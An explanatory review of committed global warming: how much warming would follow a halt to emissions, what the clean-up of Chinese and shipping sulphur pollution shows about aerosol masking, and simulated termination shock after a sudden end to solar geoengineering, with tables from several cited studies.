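Some warming influences would fade quickly too. Soot would stop settling on snow, which would then reflect more sunlight. Ozone in the lower atmosphere forms from methane, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, and lasts only weeks, so it would begin to decline at once. Methane takes longer to disappear because it must react with other chemicals in the air. Its lifetime is about 12 years, which is the time an excess takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. Methane's forcing, now 0.57 watts per square metre, would drop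 by roughly 0.3 after 12 years and 0.5 after 30.

Nitrous oxide lasts much longer, and CO2 has no single lifetime. Armour and Roe, in *Climate commitment in an uncertain world*, cite estimates that the excess CO2 would fall to about 40% of its peak within a few centuries and that the remainder would take many thousands of years to disappear.

The loss of aerosol cooling therefore dominates at first, because it is larger than methane's forcing and happens much sooner than methane's decline. The surface begins to cool later, as methane, ozone and CO2 decline.

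### How measurements give the sensitivity

Researchers use the same heat balance as before, λT = F − N, but leave out the efficacy. They measure the warming, T, and the heat uptake, N, estimate the forcing, F, and solve for the feedback parameter, λ. In 2025 the forcing was 3.10 watts per square metre, and the planet was taking up about 1.12. The other 1.98 went back to space because the surface had warmed by 1.37 °C, so λ is about 1.45 watts per square metre per degree. Dividing 3.71, the forcing from doubled CO2, by 1.45 gives an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of about 2.6 °C.

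The transient climate response (TCR) is more useful for changes over a few decades. It is the warming reached when CO2 doubles in a simulation where CO2 rises by 1% a year. Researchers estimate it by dividing the warming by the forcing, without subtracting the heat uptake, and multiplying by 3.71. The 2025 values give a TCR of about 1.6 °C.

A simple climate model can run forward from the present with the aerosols removed and each greenhouse gas declining at its own rate. This approach doesn't rely on a large model's simulation of clouds and ocean currents, and anyone can check how each input affects the result. But it assumes that the planet will respond to future changes in forcing much as it has to past ones.

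### Why uncertain aerosols matter so much

Scientists know the warming and the heat uptake fairly well, but they know the aerosol forcing much less well. Armour and Roe (2011) showed that, as a result, the net forcing and the climate's sensitivity can't be estimated independently. The more aerosols have cooled the planet, the smaller the net forcing that produced the observed warming, and the more sensitive the climate must be.

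A strong aerosol effect therefore raises the commitment, because aerosols mask more forcing that emerges when emissions stop, and each watt per square metre of that forcing causes more warming. The table shows the commitment across the range that Forster and colleagues give for aerosol forcing, with the other 2025 values held fixed.

| | Weak aerosol cooling | Central estimate | Strong aerosol cooling |
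|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.58 |
| Total forcing (W/m²) | 3.66 | 3.10 | 2.48 |
| Inferred ECS (°C) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Early warming from losing the aerosols (°C) | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Warming left after several centuries (°C) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.05 |

The aerosol forcing varies by a factor of four across the table, but the early warming varies by a factor of almost six. These early figures use the TCR and ignore the decline in methane and ozone, so the actual peaks would be lower. The last row assumes that only 40% of today's excess CO2 remains and that the ocean has fully adjusted to it. It follows Armour and Roe's formula for what they call the ultimate commitment:

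ultimate warming = present warming × lasting forcing / (present forcing − heat uptake)

They distinguish this from the transient commitment, which is the peak warming in the first decades, because the two would have different effects and call for different responses.

The formula also explains why they could not rule out very high values. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a total forcing of 1.6 watts per square metre, with a range of 0.6 to 2.4, while the ocean was absorbing about 0.7. At the bottom of that range, the denominator is zero or less, and no finite sensitivity fits the measurements. The problem is less severe now because, even with strong aerosol cooling, the values in the table give a denominator of 1.36 watts per square metre.

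Armour and Roe criticised two earlier studies, including Hare and Meinshausen's, for varying forcing and sensitivity independently. A high sensitivity combined with weak aerosol cooling, for example, would have produced more warming than was recorded. The two studies also sampled too little of each quantity's possible range, so their estimates of the commitment looked more certain than was justified by the measurements. Armour and Roe made a similar criticism of the large climate models of the time, which reproduced twentieth-century warming but covered only part of the range of forcing consistent with observations.

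### Five estimates from one set of measurements

Mauritsen and Pincus (2017), in *Committed warming inferred from observations*, used the method to estimate committed warming under several definitions. They compared 2005–2015 with 1859–1882, another period when volcanoes had little effect on the climate. The planet's heat uptake was 0.71 watts per square metre in the later period and 0.15 in the earlier one. To represent the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew each input at random from its likely range. The median ECS was 1.8 °C and the median TCR was 1.3 °C.

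| Assumption | Median warming since 1850–1899 (°C) | 5th to 95th percentile (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing stays constant until the climate has fully adjusted | 1.25 | 0.97–1.96 |
| As above, but aerosols disappear | 1.67 | 1.03–4.05 |
| Aerosols and short-lived gases disappear | 1.49 | 0.92–3.61 |
| Aerosols and short-lived gases disappear, warming within this century only | 1.31 | 0.88–2.30 |
| As above, and falling CO2 cancels the ocean's delayed warming | 1.06 | 0.71–1.85 |

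The last case comes closest to stopping all emissions. Mauritsen and Pincus added the effect of recent emissions (0.2 watts per square metre) to the loss of aerosol cooling (0.9), then subtracted the loss of short-lived gases (0.36). They multiplied the net 0.74 watts per square metre by the TCR and divided by 3.71, which gave 0.26 °C of warming beyond the roughly 0.8 °C that had already occurred.

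Mauritsen and Pincus put the risk that the commitment already exceeded 1.5 °C in 2016 at 13% in this case, or 32% if atmospheric CO2 stayed level. For 2 °C, the risks were 3% and 10%. High estimates of the commitment came almost entirely from samples with aerosol forcing stronger than −1 watt per square metre. They noted that cooling this strong may be hard to reconcile with the warming of the mid-twentieth century, if greenhouse gases and other outside influences caused that warming.

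The cancellation in the last case is an assumption taken from the CO2-only models, and Mauritsen and Pincus called it an idealisation. One reason is that losing the aerosols would warm the surface water, which would then release some CO2 and temporarily offset part of the deep ocean's uptake.

The climate sensitivity in these estimates may also be too low. Temperature records miss some of the rapid warming near the poles, and they combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea. Aerosols may cool the surface more per watt than greenhouse gases warm it, in which case they have offset more warming than the method accounts for.

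Mauritsen and Pincus expected the median of the last case to pass 1.5 °C in 2053 if forcing kept rising at its earlier rate, but estimates of both warming and forcing have since risen much faster than that. Repeating their calculation with the 2025 values, while keeping their figure for short-lived gases, gives about 0.27 °C of further warming. Added to the 1.37 °C that people have already caused, this makes about 1.6 °C.

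### The chance of passing 1.5 °C and 2 °C

In 2022, Michelle Dvorak and colleagues calculated how temperature would change over time after all emissions stop, and how the commitment grows with each year of delay. They used FaIR, a simple model that turns emissions of 39 gases and other substances into concentrations, forcing and temperature. They generated 300,000 versions with different settings and kept the 6,729 that matched measured warming, heat uptake, CO2 and estimated forcing. These versions had a median ECS of 2.9 °C and a median aerosol forcing of −1.2 watts per square metre.

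In a scenario where all emissions stop in January 2021, the temperature peaks at a median of 0.22 °C above its 2020 level. It stays above the 2020 level for about 18 years, with a likely range of 11 to 48 years, and by 2100 is about 0.4 °C below it. If only CO2 emissions stop and every other forcing stays at its present level, the temperature remains within about 0.1 °C of its starting point throughout the century.

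The early rise agrees well with Mauritsen and Pincus's 0.26 °C, but their estimate lacks the later fall. One reason is that they considered an end to fossil-fuel use, which removes only the fossil share of methane, while Dvorak's team also stopped farming's methane and nitrous oxide emissions. The two calculations may also differ in how strongly warming weakens the carbon sinks. An earlier simulation by Damon Matthews and Kirsten Zickfeld falls between them. In it, the temperature quickly rises by 0.3 to 0.4 °C, then slowly declines to about 0.2 °C above its starting level.

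If all emissions had stopped in 2021, Dvorak's team estimated a 42% chance that peak warming would reach 1.5 °C and a 2% chance that it would reach 2 °C. The chances that warming would still be at those levels in 2100 were 5% and zero, respectively. The table shows how these commitments grow if emissions follow a medium scenario before stopping.

| | 1.5 °C, 50% chance | 1.5 °C, 66% chance | 2 °C, 50% chance | 2 °C, 66% chance |
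|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping in this year leads to a peak at that level | 2024 | 2029 | 2047 | 2057 |
| Without a stop, warming reaches that level | 2031 | 2035 | 2052 | 2061 |
| Stopping in this year leaves that level of warming in 2100 | 2046 | 2055 | 2068 | After 2080 |

The world thus becomes committed to a temporary peak at a given temperature several years before it would reach that temperature with emissions continuing. It becomes committed to that temperature in the long term only well after reaching it, because a prompt stop to emissions would still let the planet cool below it. A peak lasting a decade or two affects crops, sea ice and many ecosystems, while ice sheets respond mostly to the long-term temperature.

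The calculation also gives these limits as amounts of CO2. Counting from the start of 2021, the chance that warming peaks above 1.5 °C reaches 50% after 120 billion tonnes of emissions and 66% after 340 billion. At roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, the world will have emitted about 250 billion by the end of 2026. On these estimates, warming would therefore already be more likely than not to peak above 1.5 °C even if all emissions stopped. The median limit for keeping warming below 1.5 °C at the end of the century is 1,080 billion tonnes.

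The size of the peak is uncertain mainly because the aerosol estimate is uncertain. Forster and colleagues' central value for 2025 is weaker than −1.2 watts per square metre, which on its own suggests a smaller early rise. Air pollution has also been falling, and the effects of cleaner air in China and over shipping routes allow a more direct test of the aerosol estimate. In FaIR, when emissions end in 2060, the extra warmth is shorter-lived in scenarios where pollution has already fallen sharply. The later decline is uncertain because the model leaves out thawing permafrost and shrinking ice sheets.

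An overnight stop also makes the early jump more abrupt than it would be in any real phase-out. If coal plants closed over several decades, much of the aerosol cooling would disappear before net zero, while methane and CO2 emissions were also falling. Some sulphur pollution might continue after net zero CO2 if removals balanced the remaining CO2 emissions, and part of the aerosol cooling would then persist.

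### The pattern effect at fixed forcing

*Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* (Zhou, Zelinka and colleagues, 2021) gives a higher estimate of committed warming, more than 2 °C, but it holds the forcing at its 2020 level until the climate has fully adjusted, rather than stopping all emissions. Its main result is therefore a constant-concentration commitment.

The surface of the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly in recent decades, which increases reflective cloud elsewhere and helps the planet radiate heat to space. To measure this pattern effect, Zhou and colleagues ran atmospheric models with observed sea temperatures and sea ice while keeping the forcing constant. The observed pattern increased heat loss by 0.63 ± 0.27 watts per square metre compared with the pattern expected in the long run.

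Without this correction, their inputs for 2005–2015 give a feedback parameter of (2.16 − 0.71)/0.77, or 1.88 watts per square metre per degree. Dividing the 2020 forcing of 2.46 by 1.88 gives an eventual warming of 1.31 °C. With the correction, the feedback parameter falls to 1.06 and the eventual warming rises to 2.31 °C, with a range of 1.26 to 10.3 °C. The upper end is high because subtracting another uncertain term leaves very little forcing to explain the observed warming, as in Armour and Roe's formula.

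The size of the correction depends on which record of sea temperatures the models use. A second record gave 0.33 watts per square metre, which lowers the estimate of eventual warming to 1.69 °C. Zhou and colleagues preferred the first record because models using it better matched satellite measurements of Earth's energy balance.

They also removed the aerosols and short-lived gases while keeping CO2 fixed, as Mauritsen and Pincus had done, and the correction raised the warming by 2100 from 1.32 to 1.75 °C. Mauritsen and Pincus had tested a similar effect and found that it added only 0.04 °C, or 0.12 °C with the strongest version in any model they considered. But their test covered only the change in heat loss that models simulate as the climate adjusts to greenhouse gases. Real sea temperatures also vary naturally, and this variation may have produced a recent pattern that let the planet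 lose heat unusually easily. If so, estimates from the historical record are too low, including those for stopping all emissions.

The 2.3 °C includes warming from the continued emissions needed to hold forcing fixed, but the correction still leaves less room for further emissions. Zhou and colleagues calculated that CO2 would have to be about 47 ppm lower to compensate for the pattern fading completely. That is roughly 100 PgC, or more than eight years of emissions at the current rate. The second temperature record gives about half as much.

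### Cooling after net zero greenhouse gases

Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to balance all greenhouse gas emissions with removals rather than stop emitting entirely. *Multi-century cooling after net-zero greenhouse gas emissions*, published by Nathaniel Tarshish and his co-authors in July 2026, estimates that the global temperature would then fall by at least 0.6 °C over several centuries. According to the Salata Institute, this applies if the world reaches net zero this century and sustains it.

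In CO2-only experiments, the temperature stays roughly level. It falls when people balance their remaining methane emissions by removing CO2, because the warming from past methane fades and the extra removals cool the surface. Suppose people continued to emit methane equivalent to 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and removed 5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year to balance it. Steady methane emissions would hold the concentration of methane roughly level and cause little further warming, while the cooling from the CO2 removals would accumulate. At a transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the removals would cool the surface by about 0.2 °C per century.

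*Less than net zero needed to stabilize climate*, a summary of the finding, likewise notes that the cooling is greater when CO2 removal compensates for continued methane and nitrous oxide emissions. As its title suggests, a government that wanted only to stop further warming would not need to fully offset its emissions of all these gases.

In an earlier conference abstract, *Cooling after net zero*, Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung (2025) traced the disagreement among models to two quantities, one describing how far the carbon cycle is from balance and the other how the ocean takes up heat. They narrowed the range by constraining both with several lines of evidence, and were then more than 95% confident that warming would decline after net zero. Their median estimate was a fall of 40% over the following centuries, or 0.6 °C from a starting point of 1.5 °C.

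This is more optimistic than the 1,000-year ACCESS runs, in which the surface first cooled from the loss of the other gases and then slowly warmed again. Part of the difference arises because those runs had no continuing CO2 removal. The rest depends on whether the real ocean and carbon sinks behave as Tarshish and colleagues infer or more like those in ACCESS.

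## Evidence from cleaner air in China and on shipping routes

China cut its sulphur dioxide (SO2) emissions by about three quarters from the early 2010s, and ships worldwide switched to lower-sulphur fuel in 2020. Both changes were meant to protect people's health, but they also removed some of the aerosol cooling that makes the full-stop estimates so uncertain, while greenhouse gas emissions continued. They therefore serve as natural experiments on aerosol masking.

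### How sulphate cools the planet

Coal and oil that contain sulphur release SO2 when they burn, and the gas turns into sulphate particles. Inside a cloud this takes less than an hour, but in clear air some of the gas can last for up to 20 days. The particles reflect some sunlight directly. Water vapour also condenses on them, so a cloud with more particles divides the same water among more, smaller droplets, which makes it brighter. Smaller droplets form rain more slowly, so the cloud may also last longer and cover a larger area. But smaller droplets also evaporate more easily, which can offset part of this effect.

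Adding particles to clean air brightens clouds more than adding them to dirty air, because the change in a cloud's brightness depends on the proportional change in its number of droplets. An extra 30 droplets per cubic centimetre would double the number in a clean marine cloud that had 30, but would raise it by only 10% in a polluted cloud that had 300. Eco-Business' *How low-sulphur shipping rules are affecting global warming* describes this as saturation, and notes that SO2 therefore affects the climate more in regions that emit less of it. The sea is also dark, so a brighter cloud above it makes a large difference to how much sunlight the planet reflects.

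*Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions* (Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) cites the IPCC's 2021 estimate that aerosols hide about 0.5 °C of warming, with a range of 0.22 to 0.96 °C. *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration* (Samset, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) takes a figure of 0.4 °C for 2019 from the same IPCC assessment. CICERO, Samset's climate research centre in Norway, points out that this figure did not account for China's clean-up. The full-stop calculation with the 2025 aerosol forcing also gave about 0.4 °C. A reasonable current estimate is therefore 0.4 °C, but the true value could be half or twice that.

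### China's clean-up

Until about 2010, rising sulphur emissions in China and India roughly balanced cuts in Europe and the United States. China then cut its annual SO2 emissions by around 20 million tonnes. The effect on global temperature was hard to isolate because the standard emissions scenarios had assumed a later decline, and because one region's pollution has a small effect compared with natural variation.

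Samset and colleagues used the Regional Aerosol Model Intercomparison Project (RAMIP), in which eight Earth system models simulated the years 2015 to 2049 under two scenarios, one with weak air-quality policy everywhere and one with strong policy in East Asia and weak policy elsewhere. Each model ran each scenario ten times to average out natural variation. By 2035–2049 the scenarios differed by about 20 million tonnes of SO2 a year, so the team used those years as a stand-in for the real changes since 2010. The haze over East Asia thinned in the models by nearly as much as satellites had measured.

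The cleaner air warmed the planet by an average of 0.07 °C across the models, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. Results ranged from a cooling of 0.02 °C in a NASA model to a warming of 0.15 °C in the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM. Models with little low cloud over the North Pacific tended to respond weakly, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how models simulate clouds.

Eastern and northern China warmed most, by about 1 °C in summer and winter. Much of the North Pacific warmed by more than 0.2 °C, and in winter the warming extended to North America and the Arctic. Summer rainfall increased in eastern China, and the tropical rain belt moved north. Temperature records since 2010 also show faster warming in the North Pacific, with one peak along the East Asian coast and another off western North America. The match supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the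 Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a natural cycle in the ocean's surface temperature, changed markedly over the same period and affects the same waters.

If all of this warming had appeared by 2023, it would have added about 0.05 °C per decade to the earlier trend of 0.18 °C per decade. With natural variation filtered out, the measured rate since 2010 is 0.25 °C per decade, so the clean-up could account for most of the increase. Samset and colleagues treat their figure as an upper limit because some of the warming may not have happened yet. Forster and colleagues also attribute today's high rate of human-induced warming partly to weaker aerosol cooling.

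East Asia now has less than 10 million tonnes of annual SO2 emissions left to cut, so the region should unmask less warming in future. This assumes that clouds respond in proportion to the pollution. If they become more sensitive as the air gets cleaner, cutting the last few million tonnes will unmask more warming than cutting the first few million did.

### The 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel

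On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the maximum sulphur content of ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Ships' SO2 emissions fell by about 80%, or 8 to 9 million tonnes a year. The cut was less than half the size of China's, but it came all at once and over the open ocean, where clouds are more sensitive to aerosols.

Ships can leave long bright lines in low cloud, known as ship tracks. *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?* (Gettelman, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) reviews satellite surveys and reports that visible tracks declined by 25 to 50% worldwide. Ships also brighten clouds without leaving visible tracks, so researchers can't determine the total forcing by counting tracks and have to combine observations with models.

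Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock*, simulated the loss of cloud droplets, then used satellite observations of ship tracks to work out how clouds would respond. They estimated a forcing of 0.2 ± 0.11 watts per square metre over the ocean, with about 60% from reduced cloud cover and 40% from clouds having fewer, larger droplets. Over the North Atlantic, the forcing averaged 0.56 watts per square metre. They calculated that the forcing would warm the planet by about 0.16 °C with a timescale of seven years, enough to make the 2020s warm at more than twice the long-term rate.

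Other researchers dispute the temperature figure more than the forcing. Watson-Parris and colleagues note that Yuan's team combined a forcing averaged over the ocean with a climate sensitivity that applies to the whole globe. Because the ocean covers about 70% of the planet, the global forcing is only 0.14 watts per square metre, which would cause roughly 0.06 to 0.10 °C of warming in seven years. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also suspected double counting, because the calculation added the expected warming to the observed 2020 temperature, which already included some of it.

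Gettelman and colleagues obtained a global forcing of 0.12 ± 0.03 watts per square metre from several models. In the simple climate model FaIR, this forcing caused 0.04 °C of warming by 2023 and about 0.07 °C in the long run. *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1* (Jordan and Henry, 2024) found a similar forcing of 0.139 ± 0.019, mostly from changes to clouds.

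Watson-Parris and colleagues then tested whether the warming would be detectable. They ran 18 pairs of simulations with the American model CESM2, which includes a full ocean, and reduced ship emissions in one simulation of each pair. The average warming over 2020–2040 was 0.03 °C, with a 5 to 95% range of −0.09 to +0.19 °C, so it was not clearly different from zero. No part of the globe showed a robust change in the first five years. Over 20 years, a small area of the North Atlantic warmed by about 0.2 °C.

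Quaglia and Visioni used the same model with ten runs and reported 0.2 °C of warming by 2030. Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a single year near the peak with a 20-year average. Chance also matters, because when Watson-Parris and colleagues picked ten of their 18 pairs, some selections gave an average warming of 0.05 °C and others an average cooling of 0.05 °C.

### Whether the models share a bias

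The models' agreement on a forcing of roughly 0.1 watts per square metre may be weaker evidence than it appears. *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (Smith, Henry and colleagues, 2026), a preprint still under review, attributes the agreement partly to assumptions that many of the models share. Most models assume that 2.5% of a ship's sulphur enters the air as particles rather than gas, and that these particles are at least 150 nanometres wide. In measured ship exhaust, most particles are under 90 nanometres wide, and more than 10% of the sulphur is in particles within half an hour.

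Particle size matters because the same mass of sulphate makes many more small particles than large ones, and clouds respond to the number of particles. In the British model UKESM1.1, reducing the particle size produced 10 to 79 times as many particles and raised the forcing from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31 watts per square metre. Also raising the share of sulphur emitted as particles to 10% increased the forcing to 0.41. Smith and colleagues suggest this could help explain why Hansen's group inferred a still higher value, about 0.5, from observations.

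Satellite estimates offer some support. They suggest that the fuel rule changed the clouds' effect on the energy balance by 0.8 to 2.4 watts per square metre in three ocean regions with extensive low cloud. The default model gives values about 4 to 40 times smaller, while the version with the most particles gives values about half as large as the satellite estimates.

Two anonymous referees of the preprint thought its conclusions were overstated, one because they rest on a single model. The third referee, Robert Wood, who also worked on Yuan's study, thought the result could be very important. But he doubted that it would stay the same if the model simulated ship plumes realistically instead of immediately spreading the exhaust over a grid cell more than 100 kilometres wide.

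| Study | Method | Global forcing (W/m²) | Global warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Simulated droplet loss, cloud response from satellites | 0.14 (0.2 over the ocean) | 0.16 °C over about seven years, or 0.06–0.10 °C after correction |
| Gettelman and colleagues | Several models, then a simple climate model | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.04 °C by 2023, 0.07 °C eventually |
| Jordan and Henry | UKESM1 | 0.139 ± 0.019 | |
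| Watson-Parris and colleagues | 18 pairs of CESM2 runs | About 0.11 | 0.03 °C on average over 2020–2040 |
| Smith and colleagues | UKESM1.1 with varied exhaust particles | 0.10–0.41 | Not calculated |

For now, a forcing of 0.1 to 0.15 watts per square metre has the broadest support, but the preprint gives a physical reason why it could be higher. The satellite-based estimate by Yuan and colleagues does not show whether it is, because their droplet numbers also came from a model.

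### What the two cases can establish

There is strong evidence that unmasking is real. Satellites recorded thinner haze over China and fewer ship tracks after the pollution cuts, and the physics linking these changes to extra absorbed sunlight is well understood. However, estimates of the resulting warming rely on models, not on thermometer readings alone.

Unmasking is also quick compared with deep-ocean warming, which takes centuries. Samset and colleagues cite simulations in which most of the global temperature change after a sudden SO2 cut occurs within 24 months and the rest develops over decades. The response to the shipping rule looks somewhat slower. In Gettelman's calculation, about half the warming appears within four years, and in Watson-Parris's simulations, the warming peaks in 2029.

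The two cases also fit the idea that SO2 emissions have a larger effect per tonne in clean air. In the RAMIP models that supplied the necessary data, the East Asian cuts caused a forcing of 0.06 to 0.21 watts per square metre, or about 0.003 to 0.01 per million tonnes of SO2. For ships, Gettelman's forcing and a cut of 8 million tonnes give 0.015 per million tonnes. This comparison also relies on models, so it checks their consistency but is not an independent measurement.

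Neither case can show how much warming aerosols hide worldwide. Ships accounted for about 14% of human SO2 emissions before the rule, which implies that roughly 65 million tonnes a year remained afterwards. If each of those tonnes hid as much warming as a tonne of East Asian SO2, the total would be about 0.2 °C. If each hid as much as a tonne from ships, based on Gettelman's estimate of long-run warming, the total would be nearly 0.6 °C. These two totals span most of the existing range of estimates, even before allowing for the uncertainty in each case.

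Temperature records can't narrow this range much yet. In the climate model CESM2, natural year-to-year variation in sea-surface temperature has a standard deviation of about 0.09 °C, which is larger than the expected effect of either cut. The cuts also overlapped with each other, with rising methane and with natural changes in the Pacific, including the El Niño that began in 2023. Warmer water may also change clouds, so it is hard to tell whether the clouds dimmed because of fewer particles or warmer water.

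### Warming that appears when pollution falls

The warming that aerosols hide is committed in a different sense from the zero-emissions commitment. The greenhouse gases that cause it are already in the air, and people offset part of their warming only as long as they keep emitting particles. The hidden warming appears when this pollution falls, whether or not CO2 emissions continue. Ships, for example, still burn oil and emit CO2, but their fuel now contains much less sulphur. Closing a coal plant also unmasks warming, because it ends the plant's sulphur emissions as well as its CO2 emissions.

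Governments could avoid the warming from cleaner air by leaving the air polluted, but that would seriously harm people's health. Some of this warming has already happened and is included in today's human-induced warming.

Cutting methane while cleaning the air would offset part of the warming from the loss of aerosols. Robert Allen, one of Samset's co-authors, argues in *Cleaner East Asian air unmasks a much hotter planet* (2025) that cleaner air must be accompanied by cuts in CO2 and methane. If all human methane emissions ended, the fall in methane's forcing would cool the surface by about 0.13 °C after 12 years and 0.2 °C after 30, assuming a transient climate response of 1.6 °C. This would offset about a third, and later half, of the 0.4 °C of warming that would appear if all the aerosols disappeared.

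Halving methane emissions would be a more realistic aim and would give roughly half as much cooling. After 12 years it would offset almost all of the 0.07 °C attributed to China's clean-up. The actual cooling would be somewhat greater in either case, because ozone would decline too. But methane declines much more slowly than sulphate, so methane cuts would have to start before the sulphur cuts to prevent a temporary rise in temperature. Samset and colleagues calculate that methane's forcing instead grew by 0.06 watts per square metre between 2010 and 2023, which added to the warming from cleaner air.

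## Simulations of a sudden end to solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would deliberately hide part of the greenhouse warming, as sulphur pollution already does by accident, by reflecting a small fraction of sunlight back to space. The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which high-flying aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds. No one has done this on a scale that would affect the climate, but large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economics paper, gives the example of Mount Pinatubo, which released about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide (SO2) in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C over the next two years.

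Particles in the stratosphere last about a year, while the CO2 whose warming they offset lasts for centuries, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 million tonnes of material, renewed each year, would produce a forcing of −2.5 watts per square metre and cool the planet by 2 °C. That is four times the cooling from the Pinatubo eruption, which injected a similar mass, because the sustained forcing would give the ocean time to respond.

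### What builds up behind the shield

The particles do not remove CO2, so the warming they hide increases as long as people keep emitting greenhouse gases. *The Geoengineering Put* calls this hidden warming, the difference between the actual temperature and what it would be without the particles, an "ecological debt". *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) describes the warming as "suppressed" rather than "avoided".

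CO2 emissions at the 2026 rate add about 0.2 °C of warming per decade. If solar geoengineering offset all of this warming for 50 years, it would mask about 1 °C. If it then stopped suddenly, most of that warming would appear within a decade or so. Researchers call this rapid rebound a termination shock.

### Two sets of simulations

Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira published one of the first studies of this rebound in 2007, a year before they introduced the CO2-only zero-emissions commitment (ZEC). They used the UVic model, which includes its own carbon cycle, and assumed that emissions would keep growing without any climate policy. Caldeira told Scientific American that, as far as he knew, no one had previously simulated how a geoengineering scheme would develop over a century.

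Matthews and Caldeira (2008), in *Transient climate-carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering*, report that an abrupt stop could cause warming at up to 20 times the then-current rate. The rebound was larger and lasted longer if climate sensitivity was high. Twenty times the earlier trend of 0.18 °C per decade would be 3.6 °C per decade, which could last only a few years because the rebound slows as the warming hidden by geoengineering emerges.

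Carbon sinks also grew stronger during solar geoengineering, because plants and seawater were exposed to the extra CO2 without the heat that normally weakens their uptake. This would slightly slow the growth of the masked warming. But *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) points out that sudden warming would release some of the stored carbon, causing further warming.

The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) later ran a common test, called G2, in 11 climate models. CO2 rises by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, and the modellers dim the sun just enough to offset it. After 50 years, when CO2 is about 64% above its pre-industrial level, they restore full sunlight in a single step and let CO2 keep rising for another 20 years. The 64% increase gives a forcing of about 2.7 watts per square metre, slightly less than today's total from human activity. G2 therefore masks a realistic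 amount of forcing, even though the sudden stop is artificial.

Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management (termination effect)*, report that after 50 years of geoengineering the simulated planet was on average only 0.12 °C warmer than before industrialisation, compared with 1.33 °C without geoengineering. After geoengineering stopped, this gap of about 1.2 °C shrank to 37% of its original size in an average of 6.3 years. In the first decade the planet warmed 4.1 times as fast as in runs without geoengineering. Calculated from the temperatures listed in the paper, this warming was about 1.2 °C in ten years, with individual models between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 °C. About a quarter of it came from the continued rise in CO2.

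The table compares this rate with present warming and with two emissions scenarios that Parker and Irvine (2018) use as benchmarks in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*.

| Case | Warming (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| Peak rate with strong emissions cuts (RCP2.6) | 0.2 |
| Human-induced warming today | 0.27 |
| CO2 rising by 1% a year without a shield | 0.29 |
| Peak rate with very high emissions (RCP8.5) | 0.5 |
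| First decade after the shield ends in G2 | 1.2 |

After a sudden stop, the planet would warm more than four times as fast as it does now. The rebound is quick because it mostly involves the upper ocean. The deep ocean absorbed little heat during the geoengineering, so it still holds back a small part of the warming. In the second decade after the stop, simulated temperatures averaged about 0.2 °C lower than they would have been without any geoengineering.

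The Arctic warmed by 2.4 °C in the first decade after geoengineering ended, compared with 0.7 °C per decade from rising CO2 alone, and its sea ice shrank rapidly. Global rainfall increased about seven times as fast as it did from rising CO2 alone. The models differed much more on where rainfall would change, though several simulated drying around the Mediterranean, the Caribbean and northern South America. They also differed on whether plants would grow faster or slower worldwide.

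Real particles would take a year or two to fall out of the stratosphere, so the loss of cooling would be less sudden than in G2. Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters using the British model HadGEM2-ES, which had also been used for G4, an experiment with aerosols. When the injections stopped, the gap closed with a timescale of 8.3 years, compared with 6.4 years in G2, so the slower loss of particles made the rebound only slightly gentler.

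Volcanic eruptions offer a limited check on the models. *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming*, a 2026 study, finds that the Arctic quickly started warming again once Pinatubo's particles had gone, and compares this with a termination shock. The eruption confirms that the cooling is temporary, but it can't show how large a rebound would be after decades of injections, because little extra CO2 built up in the two years or so that the particles lasted.

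### How fast species would have to move

Plants and animals can sometimes survive warming by moving to cooler places. *Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk* describes the usual measure of this movement, climate velocity, which is how fast and in what direction an organism must move to stay at the same temperature. If a region warms by 0.1 °C a year and the temperature falls by 0.01 °C with each kilometre towards the pole, the climate velocity is 10 kilometres a year.

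In 2018, Christopher Trisos and colleagues calculated these speeds from G4 runs in four models. G4 combines a medium emissions scenario with a fairly small amount of geoengineering, 5 million tonnes of SO2 injected each year from 2020 to 2070. In the decade after the injections stopped, the median climate velocity was 10.4 kilometres a year on land and 12.8 at sea. This was more than four times the speed of recent decades on land and more than six times at sea. Both speeds were nearly three times those in the same scenario without geoengineering.

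Animals have shifted their ranges by only about 1.7 kilometres a year on average in response to recent warming. In the places with the most mammal species, temperatures would move faster than 93% of the mammals studied typically spread. On 29% of land, the temperature and rainfall that a species is used to would also move at more than twice the speed expected without geoengineering and in sharply different directions, so the species could follow one but not the other.

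Climate velocity measures exposure to change and does not predict extinctions. It is high in the tropics partly because temperature varies little from place to place there, so species must move far to stay at the same temperature after even modest warming. Some species could tolerate the warming where they are, though many tropical species already live close to their heat limits. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, a 2024 update by a United Nations panel, warns that suddenly starting large-scale solar geoengineering could also be harmful.

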